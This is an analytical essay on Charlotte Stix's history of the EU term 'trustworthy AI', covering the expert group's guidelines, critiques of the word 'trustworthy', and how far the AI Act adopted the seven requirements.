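# Charlotte Stix's history of the term "trustworthy artificial intelligence"

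## What does the paper ask, and how did the EU define trustworthy AI?

"Trustworthy AI" is the European Union's name for the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) it wants companies and public bodies to build and use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a panel of 52 experts called the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which defined the term in its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019. Under the Guidelines, AI is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. Governments and international bodies outside the EU have since used the term.

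In *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, Charlotte Stix (2022) observes that government policy documents on AI usually begin by defining AI, and that many go on to describe the type of AI the government would like to see. She calls such a description a "north star", an overarching goal that readers without technical training can also understand. She asks what the EU's north star, "trustworthy AI", means, where it came from, what effect it has had abroad and what is wrong with it. The AI HLEG's experts had already used the image in their *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), where they wrote that they "set Trustworthy AI as our north star".

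Stix argues that the EU defined "trustworthy AI" unusually well, that the word "trustworthy" is still misleading, and that other governments adopted the word largely without the definition. Her whole argument depends on the quality of the EU's definition, since other governments can only have stripped the term of its meaning if the EU had given it a clear one.

Stix wrote the article as a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology. She had earlier coordinated the expert group whose work she assesses, but she does not mention this in the article, which carries a declaration of no competing interests. She most likely took over as coordinator from the lawyer Nathalie Smuha in 2019, after the experts had finished the Guidelines, and held the post while the group tested and revised its assessment list. This timing is inferred from several sources, and the two may have overlapped. The contact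 page of the December 2018 draft lists Smuha as coordinator. She had left by August 2019, since Smuha (2019), *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, refers to her time as coordinator in the past tense. Stix's CV at the European Forum Alpbach places her in the Commission's AI and robotics unit in 2017 and 2018, and after that at Cambridge and as an adviser to the Montreal company Element AI. The expert group served from 2018 to 2020, according to the European Commission's *Gry Hasselbalch*, a profile of one of its members. INFORMATIK 2021's *Charlotte Stix*, a conference speaker page, lists the coordinator post among her most recent.

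If it is right, Stix knew the group from the inside but did not run the negotiations over the definition, and Smuha is the better witness to those. Stix may also have a stake in how the group's work is judged. In addition to being coordinator, she contributed to the EU's AI strategy while at the Commission, according to DigiChina's *Charlotte Stix*, an earlier biography. A job that ended about two years before need not count as a competing interest, and the article hardly defends the EU's term. Still, a reader has reason to check her praise, because she praises what the expert group wrote and criticizes mainly the word and what others did with it.

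Stix is now Chief Governance Officer of Apollo Research, which advises governments on the danger of people losing control of AI systems. She led the chapter on that danger in the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

### Four rival names

Before discussing the EU's term, Stix reviews a selection of four other terms used in government. All four refer to AI that benefits society.

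| Term | Who promoted it | What Stix finds vague in it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical AI | No single sponsor; it spread with a wave of ethics charters and public debate | Its ambiguity adds to its appeal and puts no duty on the user to define it; some may take it to mean a machine that is itself a moral agent |
| AI for good | The UN's telecommunications agency above all, and also industry | Nothing particular to this term, only that all four are open to interpretation |
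| Beneficial AI | Researchers, through the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar conference | Outside AI safety research it has widened to cover any AI that helps society and avoids harm |
| Responsible AI | Industry in particular, Stix suspects | It refers more often to the people and processes behind a system than to the system |

Stix's criticism is uneven, since she criticizes "ethical AI" strongly but has almost nothing against "AI for good". The UN's use of "AI for good" even has a written standard, because one can ask whether a project serves the Sustainable Development Goals. "Beneficial AI" also had a document, the Asilomar AI Principles, which 5,720 people signed, including 1,797 AI and robotics researchers. Stix's claim for the EU still holds, because she limits it to governments. But the advantage she finds in the EU's term comes from the document that the experts attached to it.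 The word "trustworthy" is as open to interpretation as "responsible", as she acknowledges later in the article.

### From two components to three

The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018. One of the strategy's three aims was an adequate ethical and legal framework, and in June the Commission set up the expert group to write ethics guidelines and a set of policy and investment recommendations. Several member states had already begun their own ethics exercises. According to Smuha, the Commission feared that companies in a single market would face a confusing number of principles, and it wanted one European framework that did more than list them.

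The 52 experts came from 28 countries and from universities, companies, consumer organisations, NGOs and trade unions. They had six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it, a timetable that drew heavy criticism, including from some members. Smuha points out that another Commission group, on digital change in the labour market, had the same nine months but only nine members. The experts had to seek consensus and could vote only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent, but none did. The Guidelines nonetheless open with a notice that not every member necessarily agrees with every statement in them.

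The draft, published on 18 December 2018, divided trustworthy AI into two components. The first was "ethical purpose", which covered fundamental rights, applicable regulation, and core principles and values. The second was technical robustness, included because even well-meant AI can do harm if its makers lack technical mastery. The draft set out five principles and ten requirements under these components. The group then held a six-week open consultation and received more than 500 comments.

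The definition changed after numerous commenters complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law. They thought this would confuse readers at best, and at worst it looked like ethics washing, which here meant offering voluntary principles as a substitute for binding rules. The draft put a company's legal duties and moral aspirations under the same heading, in a document with no legal force. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text and remove the risk. The task force split "ethical purpose" into two separate requirements, that AI be lawful and that it be ethical, with robustness as the remaining component. The group also stressed more strongly that the Guidelines were non-binding and did not replace regulation.

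Stix says of this step only that the group implemented public feedback. The missing detail matters for her argument because she treats the breadth of the three components as evidence of how much the concept covers, but according to Smuha, the group made the lawful component separate as a correction, to make clear that obeying the law was not voluntary.

Other disagreements were deeper but left fewer traces in the final document. The most bitter was over whether to list artificial general intelligence (a machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can) and "artificial moral agents" (machines that reach and act on moral judgments of their own) among the concerns. Members agreed that long-term risks deserved study but not that these were such risks, and they argued about it until the last hour of the last meeting. The outside commenters were split the same way. Some people found the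 document's tone about AI too gloomy and others too cheerful. Members also fought over the "principle of beneficence", the duty to do good, which was one of the draft's five principles but is not among the final four. Smuha reports that on these most controversial points, members often did not divide by whether they came from industry, academia or civil society.

Smuha wrote in her own name, but she had run the process, and her article defends it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, gives a harsher account, saying that the experts gave up their "red lines" against certain uses of AI.

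On some matters the comments agreed, and the group followed them. It dropped the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" as too narrow, because the framework ought to cover any system used in Europe, wherever its maker is based. It also added a section on what to do when requirements conflict. The experts delivered the final text in March 2019 and published it on 8 April. The Commission welcomed it the same day in a Communication, a formal policy statement that needs the agreement of every Commission department. Expert reports rarely get one, according to Smuha, and the Commission has around 700 active expert groups.

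### Principles and requirements

In the final text, "lawful" means complying with all applicable laws and regulations, "ethical" means adhering to ethical principles and values, and "robust" covers both a system's technical side and its effects on society. The group considered each component necessary but not sufficient on its own.

The Guidelines have three chapters, which progress from abstract to concrete. The first contains four principles, which the group drew from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning roughly that people can find out how and why a system reaches its results. The second contains seven requirements that the group derived from these principles. The explanations below condense those in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*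 (2019). The right-hand column lists each requirement's nearest equivalents among the draft's ten, judging by their names.

| Requirement | What it means | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | The system helps people make informed decisions, and people keep it under proper oversight | Respect for human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong | Robustness; safety |
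| Privacy and data governance | Personal data stay protected, the data are of good quality, and only those with a legitimate reason have access | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | People know they are dealing with an AI system, know its limits, and can get an explanation of its decisions | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities, and its makers involve those it affects | Non-discrimination; design for all |
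| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits everyone, future generations included, and its makers consider its effects on society and the environment | No equivalent |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people can seek redress | Accountability |

The number of requirements therefore fell from ten to seven mostly through merging. Only societal and environmental well-being was new as a separate requirement.

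The third chapter is an assessment list that turns each requirement into questions for the people who build or deploy a system. The experts were least happy with this part. They had planned to test the list on a few real uses of AI before releasing it but ran out of time, so they persuaded the Commission to run a pilot after publication. The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and had more than 350 participants, according to the European Commission. In July 2020 the group presented the revised version as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a checklist that organisations can fill in online.

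### How clear is the definition?

Stix claims that the EU was the first government, and in 2022 still the only one, to set out its preferred term in "clear, identifiable, and verifiable requirements". Leaving aside whether it was the first, the Guidelines fit some of these three adjectives better than others.

The requirements are identifiable, and each breaks down further. Technical robustness, for example, covers resilience to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. The Commission's Communication of April 2019, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168* (2019), reports that stakeholders welcomed the requirements' concrete guidance. The Commission was describing its own project, but Smuha also considers the Guidelines concrete. She contrasts them with the relatively abstract principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a month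 later. The Guidelines go as far as requiring that auditors be able to examine systems above a certain level of risk.

Stix and the European Commission differ on how the seven requirements fit into the definition. Stix places all seven under the ethical component, so a system would have to meet every one of them to satisfy that component alone. The Commission's page applies them to the definition as a whole, as things that AI systems "should meet in order to be deemed trustworthy". The list itself supports the Commission's reading, because one of the seven, technical robustness and safety, repeats the robust component under nearly the same name, and Stix's arrangement would count it twice. The AI HLEG also wrote in its draft that the chapter on requirements tackled "both ethical purpose and technical robustness". Stix's reading has some support, because the group derived the requirements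 from four principles that it presented as ethical imperatives. Even so, the seven are better read as spelling out trustworthiness in general, or at least its ethical and robust components together. The slip does little harm to her history of the term, but the disagreement between Stix, a former coordinator of the group, and the Commission's own website is more of a problem for the claim of clarity.

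The lawful component has hardly any content of its own. In the draft, the experts assumed compliance with the law and offered their guidance as a complement to it. The final text made lawfulness a component but still left its substance to existing legislation, much of which, as Smuha notes, already applied to AI. A developer has to consult that legislation to learn what "lawful" requires, and the requirements change whenever the law does. Lawfulness is still the easiest of the three components to verify, because courts and regulators can decide whether a system complies with the law.

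For the rest, "verifiable" is too strong. A few items can be checked with a yes or no, such as whether users learn that they are dealing with a machine or whether a fallback plan exists, but most cannot. The Commission's summary lists "proper" oversight, "adequate" data governance and social impact that should be "carefully considered", without a figure or test for any of them. It also does not define how accurate a system must be or how much bias is unfair. The assessment list would have been the place for such thresholds, but it consists of questions. ALTAI is a self-assessment, so the organisation that wants to call its system trustworthy also judges whether it is. The group had warned in the draft that no such list would ever be exhaustive and that the exercise was "not about ticking boxes", which is sensible advice but hard to reconcile with verification by anyone else.

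The section on trade-offs has the same problem. Requirements can conflict. For example, a developer who wants to find and correct bias may need personal data that privacy rules protect. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the Guidelines state that the system "should not proceed in that form". But the Guidelines are voluntary, and in practice the developer decides whether an acceptable trade-off exists and has the most to lose if none does. Stix accepts the larger point elsewhere in her article, noting that no law governs what people may call trustworthy AI and arguing that third parties should be able to check developers' work.

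The group left out thresholds partly by choice. It decided that one set of requirements could cover all AI but that their implementation had to vary, because a system that recommends songs raises different concerns from one that recommends medical treatment. No single threshold would work for both. The experts also thought voluntary guidance was not enough. In their June 2019 recommendations, they asked the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. They wanted legislation to set requirements that an outsider could enforce, and the EU's AI Act later set some.

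## Is "trustworthy" the wrong word for a technology?

Stix raises two objections to the EU's term. The first, conflation, is that "trustworthy AI" has at least five meanings, which people can easily confuse. The second, washing out, is that the term loses its defined meaning as others repeat it.

### Five meanings

Stix lists the meanings without an example, but hiring software shows how they differ. Suppose a company buys a system that scores recorded job interviews. The developer trained it on the company's past hiring decisions, and it reproduces them accurately. The company's managers tended to reject people with foreign accents, so the system does too.

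| Meaning | Does the interview system qualify? |
|---|---|
| People can trust it to function properly and safely | Yes, in that it does what its developer built it to do |
| It deserves the trust of those who use or encounter it | It depends on the person: a recruiter who wants more of the same can rely on it, but an applicant with an accent cannot |
| Those people see it as trustworthy | Perhaps, if they believe the vendor and know nothing about the accents |
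| Those people experience it as trustworthy | Perhaps not, if they get low scores and no explanation |
| It deserves everyone's trust | No, because it treats one group unfairly |

Stix does not explain how seeing a system as trustworthy differs from experiencing it as trustworthy. Probably the first is an opinion, which someone could form from a brochure, and the second comes from contact with the system.

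Three of the five meanings describe the system, and two describe people's attitudes to it. Confusing the system with the attitudes is the most harmful mistake, because a vendor asked for trustworthy software could then offer a survey showing that its customers are satisfied. The AI HLEG defined trustworthiness by the system's properties, but it also hoped to change attitudes, and in its 2018 draft it expected its approach to "generate user trust" and lead to wider use of AI.

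Stix illustrates the difference between being trusted and being trustworthy with the Tinder Swindler, a con man from a Netflix documentary whose victims trusted him although he did not deserve it. She argues that we usually have to guess whether people are trustworthy from their past behaviour and reputation, but that we should not settle for guessing about a technology, because we can ask for fairly complete information and have experts check it.

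Researchers make the same mistake. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) screened 235 papers containing the word "trustworthiness", published from 2018 to 2025 at AIES and FAccT, two major conferences on AI ethics, and reviewed the 43 that engage with the concept. It found a "problematic conflation" between measuring trust, which is a state of mind, and measuring the properties of a system that would justify it. Some papers used questionnaires or counted how often participants agreed with the AI, while others measured the system's accuracy. In 34 of the 43, the researchers did not explicitly verify or validate trustworthiness. The wider literature is probably even less rigorous, since the review excluded papers that call for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it.

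*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in software engineering, where researchers rarely define trust. Some studies, co-authored by employees of companies such as Microsoft and Google, treat a programmer's acceptance of AI-generated code as trust in the AI. But many programmers use these assistants while distrusting their accuracy, so acceptance cannot be the same as trust.

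### Trusting a plane or its makers

Stix next argues that we do not normally call a plane or a car trustworthy. We rely on it because it has passed the necessary tests, and if we trust anyone, we trust the people and institutions behind it. She cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who wrote in 2018 that no one should trust AI. In *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, Freiman (2022) finds two arguments in Bryson's essay. One is that trust exists only between peers, and people and machines are not peers. The other is that people who run complex organisations already keep records of who did what, and courts and regulators already hold carmakers to account. If AI developers have to answer for their products in the same way, nobody needs to trust the products.

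Both arguments rest on a distinction that Freiman traces partly to the philosopher Annette Baier. Someone we trust can betray us, whereas something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. On this view, trust involves a belief about the other party's goodwill or commitments, and a machine has neither. Ordinary speech is less strict, since people say they trust their bathroom scales. Whether a plane can be "trustworthy" is partly a matter of linguistic taste, and Stix says only that it is questionable.

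The expert group had heard this objection before Stix made it. Some commenters on the 2018 draft complained that trust is for relations between people. According to Smuha, the group responded by adding a paragraph to the final Guidelines that extends trustworthiness to "all actors and processes" around a system throughout its life cycle. By that standard, the interview system is trustworthy only if its developer and the employer are too. Stix does not mention the paragraph, but she reaches much the same conclusion when she says that we really want to trust the people who build, test and deploy a system. Her objection therefore applies more to the phrase than to the definition. It still has some force, because most people who encounter the phrase will not have read the paragraph.

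Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, went further than Stix. In an April 2019 newspaper article, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He wrote that only people can be trustworthy, and that good, robust AI would just help an untrustworthy company or government behave badly more effectively. A year later he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher from the group, repeated the point in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, though they also called the EU's emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable". The added paragraph partly answers Metzinger, since a system in the hands of such a company would not meet the definition, but it helps little when the company does the assessment itself.

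Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reply to the charge of nonsense directly. They reconstruct it in three steps:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have none of these.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion is that calling AI either trustworthy or untrustworthy makes no sense, like calling a number red. Zanotti and his co-authors accept the second step for current systems but think the first should apply only to trust between people. For AI, they ask what purpose the concept is meant to serve.

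Zanotti and colleagues' main example is software that detects skin cancer from images. Such systems often match or outperform doctors in tests, but some perform significantly worse on dark skin, and nobody can reconstruct how they reach a diagnosis, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible for a wrong one. "Reliable" might describe the test results, but it does not cover these problems well, particularly if developers measure reliability only on test data. Zanotti and colleagues want "trustworthy" to cover both reliability and the ethical questions. They treat trust in AI and trust in people as two notions with a common core. In both, reliability is necessary but not enough, and the person who trusts is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome.

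I think this answers Metzinger well, because it gives the term a coherent meaning, but it does not answer Stix. A coherent technical meaning can still mislead people who know only the everyday one, and the defenders mostly do not address that problem. They do expose a weakness in her position, though. When Stix describes what policy should encourage, she asks for systems that function as expected and are legal and robust, but she leaves out the ethical component. She cannot have meant to drop it, since she soon afterwards asks for deployment in line with fundamental rights and ethics. But it is easy to leave out when one talks about testing instead of trust.

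Several philosophers have proposed replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Freiman is sympathetic to their reasoning but doesn't expect the change to happen. "Trustworthy AI" is already widely used, including in proposed legislation, and he thinks correcting everyone who uses it would waste ethicists' limited resources.

### Does the word turn a system into a person?

We trust people when we cannot know their intentions. Stix argues that calling an AI system trustworthy therefore suggests that it has hidden intentions, and that we should be content not to know them. She fears that people will then expect less explanation of how the system works. Transparency is one of the Guidelines' seven requirements, so her complaint is again about what the word suggests to people who have not read them.

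The philosopher Ophelia Deroy made a fuller version of this argument in 2023, aimed at expert committees and public institutions. Companies may have commercial reasons for loose language, but Deroy holds official bodies to a higher standard. She examines several possible excuses for them. One is that AI is human-like or soon will be, but she finds no agreement on this and no reliable forecast. Another is that the word matches how ordinary people already think. The evidence on that is mixed. In one study people ascribed as much intention to humanoid robots as to humans, but in others they cooperated less once they knew their partner was a bot. A third excuse is that the law already treats companies as persons. Deroy replies that a document relying on this analogy would have to make it explicit, and most do not.

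Stix and Deroy both assume that the word influences people, but this is hard to confirm because there seems to be no experiment that compares how much people trust the same system with and without the label "trustworthy". The closest work that Mehrotra and colleagues list is about certification labels and descriptions that make a system sound more or less human. A certificate implies outside checking, which the word alone does not, so results about certificates would not show whether the word itself influences people.

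Stix also worries that people may hold the system itself responsible for being trustworthy, rather than its makers. She calls this speculative and says that it reflects no ongoing policy discussion. Freiman states the same worry more firmly, warning that misplaced trust could weaken accountability and liability, but he gives no case where the word had this effect. A law that Stix describes elsewhere in her article is evidence against the worry, because it clearly makes employers responsible. Illinois requires employers who use AI to analyse video interviews to notify applicants, explain how the system works and obtain consent.

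Stix's weakest evidence is a comment from ALLAI, an organisation that three members of the expert group founded. She presents it as a sign that even some of the experts thought the word "trustworthy" needed clarification. ALLAI was commenting on a clause in the proposed AI Act about systems that score people's trustworthiness, and it asked what a person's trustworthiness was supposed to be. It said in the same passage that it liked the term "for obvious reasons", and it was not objecting to the phrase "trustworthy AI".

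Stix also uses the comment to ask why we would evaluate a technology by its trustworthiness if we cannot measure that of a person. But the Guidelines list what a trustworthy system must do, and no such list exists for people, so the technology may well be easier to assess. The argument also fits poorly with her plane example, which treats people as the proper objects of trust. The comment does support her point about conflation, because the Commission used one word both for a quality it wanted in machines and for a score it did not want governments to give their citizens.

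### Washing out and ethics washing

Stix compares washing out to the game of telephone, in which a sentence changes as it passes along a line of people. "Trustworthy" is familiar and appealing, so people repeat it without the definition. Since no law governs the term, a company can use it to reassure customers without meeting any of the requirements.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whereas ethics washing is a way to look responsible or delay regulation without changing one's conduct. Stix treats ethics washing as one thing that can happen to a vague term. She says her review of policy documents shows the term is already used as a marketing tool, but those documents come from governments and international bodies, not from companies that sell AI. Deroy gives a corporate example, an ethics project that Microsoft funded under the tagline "Trustworthy AI", but does not claim that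 it was a sham.

In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Probasco, Toney and Curlee of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked for differences in meaning on a larger scale. The title refers to a character in *The Princess Bride* who doubts that another man understands the word he keeps using. The researchers took twelve terms from a risk framework by NIST, the US standards agency, and added "trust". They searched for these 13 terms in the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021, and found at least one in 322,209 papers, or about 14 percent.

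For each term, they also read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021, 650 in all. The papers usually used most terms as NIST does, but there were large exceptions. About a third of the papers on "reliability" were about using AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Only about half of the papers on "safety" used the word in NIST's sense. Nearly two-thirds of the abstracts with "bias" used the word in a technical sense, for a normal part of an algorithm, and the rest were about racial or gender bias.

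The study is good evidence that policymakers and engineers can use the same words for different things. It is weaker evidence that terms lose their meaning over time. Probasco and colleagues did not search for the phrase "trustworthy AI" or ask whether its meaning had faded, and engineers' use of "bias" is not a corruption of the policy term.

### Metzinger and the red lines

Metzinger thinks the problem began inside the expert group. He called trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry", as Freiman quotes him, and the Guidelines "deliberately vague". In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he accused technology companies of building an industry of ethics washing.

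His main evidence is what happened to the "red lines", uses of AI that the EU should rule out altogether. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, an article that the research organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English, tell the story from interviews with members. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to draw up the list. After several workshops they proposed to rule out, among other things:

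- research on autonomous weapons
- the scoring of citizens
- automated identification of people by their faces
- AI systems that conceal what they are

According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and uses "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, supports his account. She attributes the removal to the head of Digitaleurope, a technology industry lobby group, who declined to comment. By Klöver and Fanta's count, half of the 52 experts represented companies or their associations, and only four specialised in ethics. Haggstrom (2019), an outside academic who worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, shares his disappointment.

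These witnesses were all on the losing side, but two members from different fields agree on what happened and nobody in the article denies it, so I accept that industry members got the term removed. Metzinger also claims that no non-negotiable principles remain, which is too strong. Smuha points out that the Guidelines describe some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and not open to trade-offs. They also list covert AI, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons as critical concerns, and in June 2019 the same experts asked the EU to explore binding rules on them. Still, the red lines became warnings, and that is a loss because a company can't tell from an absolute right to dignity whether it may use facial recognition.

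Pressure to delete material came from academics as well as industry. A section on the long-term risks of highly intelligent AI shrank to a footnote after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw over it.

Stix does not cite Metzinger, although he had published his criticism three years earlier and had sat on the group that she coordinated. The omission matters because she thinks the experts gave the term a clear meaning that others then lost, while he thinks they left it vague from the start. Her view has some support from critics of the process. Klöver and Fanta found the Guidelines "remarkably concrete", and Metzinger himself called them the best in the world on the subject.

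Metzinger has a point about marketing, however. In the 2018 draft, the AI HLEG hoped to develop "a unique brand of AI" that would make Europe a leader. Metzinger does not object to that ambition. In a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, he called the basic European idea exactly right and suggested that ethically trustworthy technology could be Europe's selling point against the United States and China. But he wanted binding, enforceable rules behind the brand.

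### Who would police "trustworthy AI™"?

If no new term is introduced, Stix suggests writing "trustworthy AI™" for the original sense, which includes all three components. This works well in her article, where it lets her distinguish governments that adopted the definition from those that adopted only the word.

Treating the term as a trademark is much less convincing as a remedy for misuse. A trademark protects a name because its owner decides who may use it and can sue others who do. Stix names no owner, and the expert group's mandate ended in 2020. The Commission could take over, but it would have only the group's self-assessment checklist to go by. A company could therefore award itself the mark, and an independent assessor would have no thresholds to apply.

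Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong, whose work Freiman reviews, are sceptical of attempts to sell trustworthy AI as "a ready-made label or brand". They think people should trust only the democratic and political culture around a product, and that technical standards can hardly create such a culture without the public's involvement. Stix is closer to a solution when she asks for audits, regulation and access for third parties who can verify developers' work. These would give customers a reason to believe a company's claims, with or without such a label.

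## What became of the definition in the AI Act?

Stix wanted regulation to back the word "trustworthy", and the EU was already working on some. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sorts AI systems by risk. The Act bans a few uses and allows high-risk systems, such as hiring software, on the market only if they meet a list of obligations. Regulators elsewhere have mostly issued guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, while the EU chose binding rules. The Act entered into force in August 2024, about 20 months after Stix's article appeared.

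Working from the proposal, Stix writes that many of the obligations for high-risk systems match areas of the expert group's definition. In a footnote she makes the stronger claim that they "closely match the seven key requirements". She concludes that the definition was highly influential and fed into regulation.

Stix is right about where the Act's obligations came from, and the evidence goes beyond the similarity of the two lists. In the memorandum attached to its 2021 proposal, the Commission stated that it had derived the requirements from the Guidelines. Under *Recital 7* of the final Act, the rules for high-risk systems should also take the Guidelines into account. It is less clear how closely the obligations match the Guidelines.

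### The seven requirements in the final text

The table compares each requirement with its nearest counterpart in the adopted text, as published by the Council of the European Union. A "full" match means binding obligations cover the requirement's main points, though only for high-risk systems. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system, such as an employer.

| Requirement | Counterpart in the Act | Match |
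|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it (Article 14); deployers must assign competent people to do so (Article 26) | Full |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management throughout the life cycle (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Full, though a fallback plan is optional |
| Privacy and data governance | Rules on the origin, quality and preparation of data (Article 10); privacy stays with existing data protection law (Article 2) | Partial |
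| Transparency | Automatic logs (Article 12); instructions that explain the system's abilities and limits (Article 13); notice to the people it helps to make decisions about (Article 26) | Full |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10); limits on biased feedback loops (Article 15); accessibility (Article 16); a fundamental rights assessment by some deployers (Article 27) | Partial |
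| Societal and environmental well-being | No general obligation; voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95) | Missing |
| Accountability | Technical documentation (Article 11); quality management (Article 17); cooperation with authorities (Article 21) | Partial |

Stix's weaker statement holds up well. The stronger one fits three of the seven requirements, and it fails for societal and environmental well-being.

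Article 1 names environmental protection among the Act's aims, but the risk management that Article 9 requires covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could meet every obligation in Articles 9 to 15 with a system that wastes enormous amounts of electricity. The Act deals with environmental harm mainly after it happens, by requiring companies to report "serious incidents", which include serious harm to the environment. The Act also gives little force to the Guidelines' concern for society. Recital 27 mentions monitoring the long-term effects of AI on society and democracy, but no article obliges the maker of a high-risk system to do so.

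It is harder to say whether the Act requires non-discrimination. The developer of the software that scores job interviews and marks down foreign accents would have to use sufficiently representative data, examine it for bias and take measures against any bias found. A developer who had simply copied a company's past hiring decisions would struggle to comply. But the duty covers only bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. Marking down applicants with cheap webcams is also unfair, but it probably falls outside those categories.

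The Act also requires less of the employer than the Guidelines do. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. An ordinary private employer is exempt, but it must tell applicants that it uses the software. Under the Act, involving the people a system affects and building diverse design teams are voluntary.

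The AI Act is more precise than the Guidelines about using personal data to correct bias. The Guidelines left developers to weigh this use against privacy. Article 10 of the Act allows a company to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if other data would not be enough to correct the bias. The company must restrict access to the data, share them with nobody and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

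Accountability in the Guidelines covers auditability, the reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs and redress, according to Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The Act is strong on the first two. Companies must keep their documentation for ten years and show it to authorities on request. The Act is weaker on redress, since people can complain to an authority and in some cases demand an explanation of a decision, but must use other laws to seek compensation.

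### What happened to the term itself

"Trustworthy AI" is more prominent in the final Act than in the 2021 proposal, the version Stix read. Article 1 now begins by stating the Act's purpose, which includes promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The proposal's Article 1 had no such statement. But Article 3 of the final Act still doesn't define trustworthy AI, although it defines 68 other terms, including "risk", "deep fake" and "publicly accessible space".

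Recital 27 comes closest to defining the term. Recitals give the reasons for a law and help courts interpret it, but they impose no duties of their own. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements but leaves out the three components (lawful, ethical and robust). It also describes the requirements as "non-binding ethical principles", which gives Stix some support for placing all seven under the ethical component.

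According to the same recital, the seven principles should help ensure that AI is "trustworthy and ethically sound", which suggests that ethics is an addition to trustworthiness rather than part of it. The Council of the European Union's public summary, *Artificial intelligence act*, likewise describes the law's aim as "safe, ethical and trustworthy" AI. Stix feared that the term would lose its meaning as other governments repeated it, but by 2024 the EU's own legislators had begun to drift from the definition.

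The Guidelines keep one practical role. Under Article 95, the Commission's AI Office and the member states must help organisations draw up voluntary codes of conduct, which can include "applicable elements" of the Guidelines. Recital 165 encourages the makers of all AI systems, high-risk or not, to apply such elements, and lists them beside environmental sustainability, accessibility and inclusive design, all of which the Guidelines already cover. The legislators seem to have treated the definition as a set of items to choose from, whereas the experts considered every component necessary.

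The European Parliament had wanted to give the definition a larger role in the Act. Article 4a of its June 2023 negotiating position set out general principles for all AI systems, which were the seven requirements without accountability. Developers and deployers would have had to make their "best efforts" to follow them. High-risk systems could satisfy the principles by meeting their other obligations, and the article created no new obligations for other systems. Even so, it would have put most of the definition into an operative part of the law and applied it to music recommenders as well as hiring software.

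Negotiators dropped the article before reaching a deal that December. Recital 27 repeats Parliament's descriptions of the principles almost word for word, but without the duty to follow them. This reuse probably explains why the recital names seven principles but describes only six, omitting accountability.

### Trustworthy or acceptably risky?

The Act improves on the Guidelines most clearly in enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must complete a conformity assessment, which is a procedure for demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements. It works roughly as follows:

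1. The provider tests the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and compiles technical documentation.
2. Either the provider or a "notified body", an independent assessor approved by a national authority, checks that the system complies.
3. The provider signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking, the mark that toys and medical devices also carry in Europe.
4. The provider monitors the system after sale, and repeats the assessment if the system changes substantially.

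For most high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, including hiring software, the provider carries out the second step itself. Self-assessment, as in the experts' checklist, therefore remains, but an authority can now demand the evidence, and providers that break the rules risk a fine. The CE marking is the kind of controlled label that Stix's "trustworthy AI™" would have needed, but it certifies compliance with the Act, and the Act does not reserve the word "trustworthy" for systems that carry the marking.

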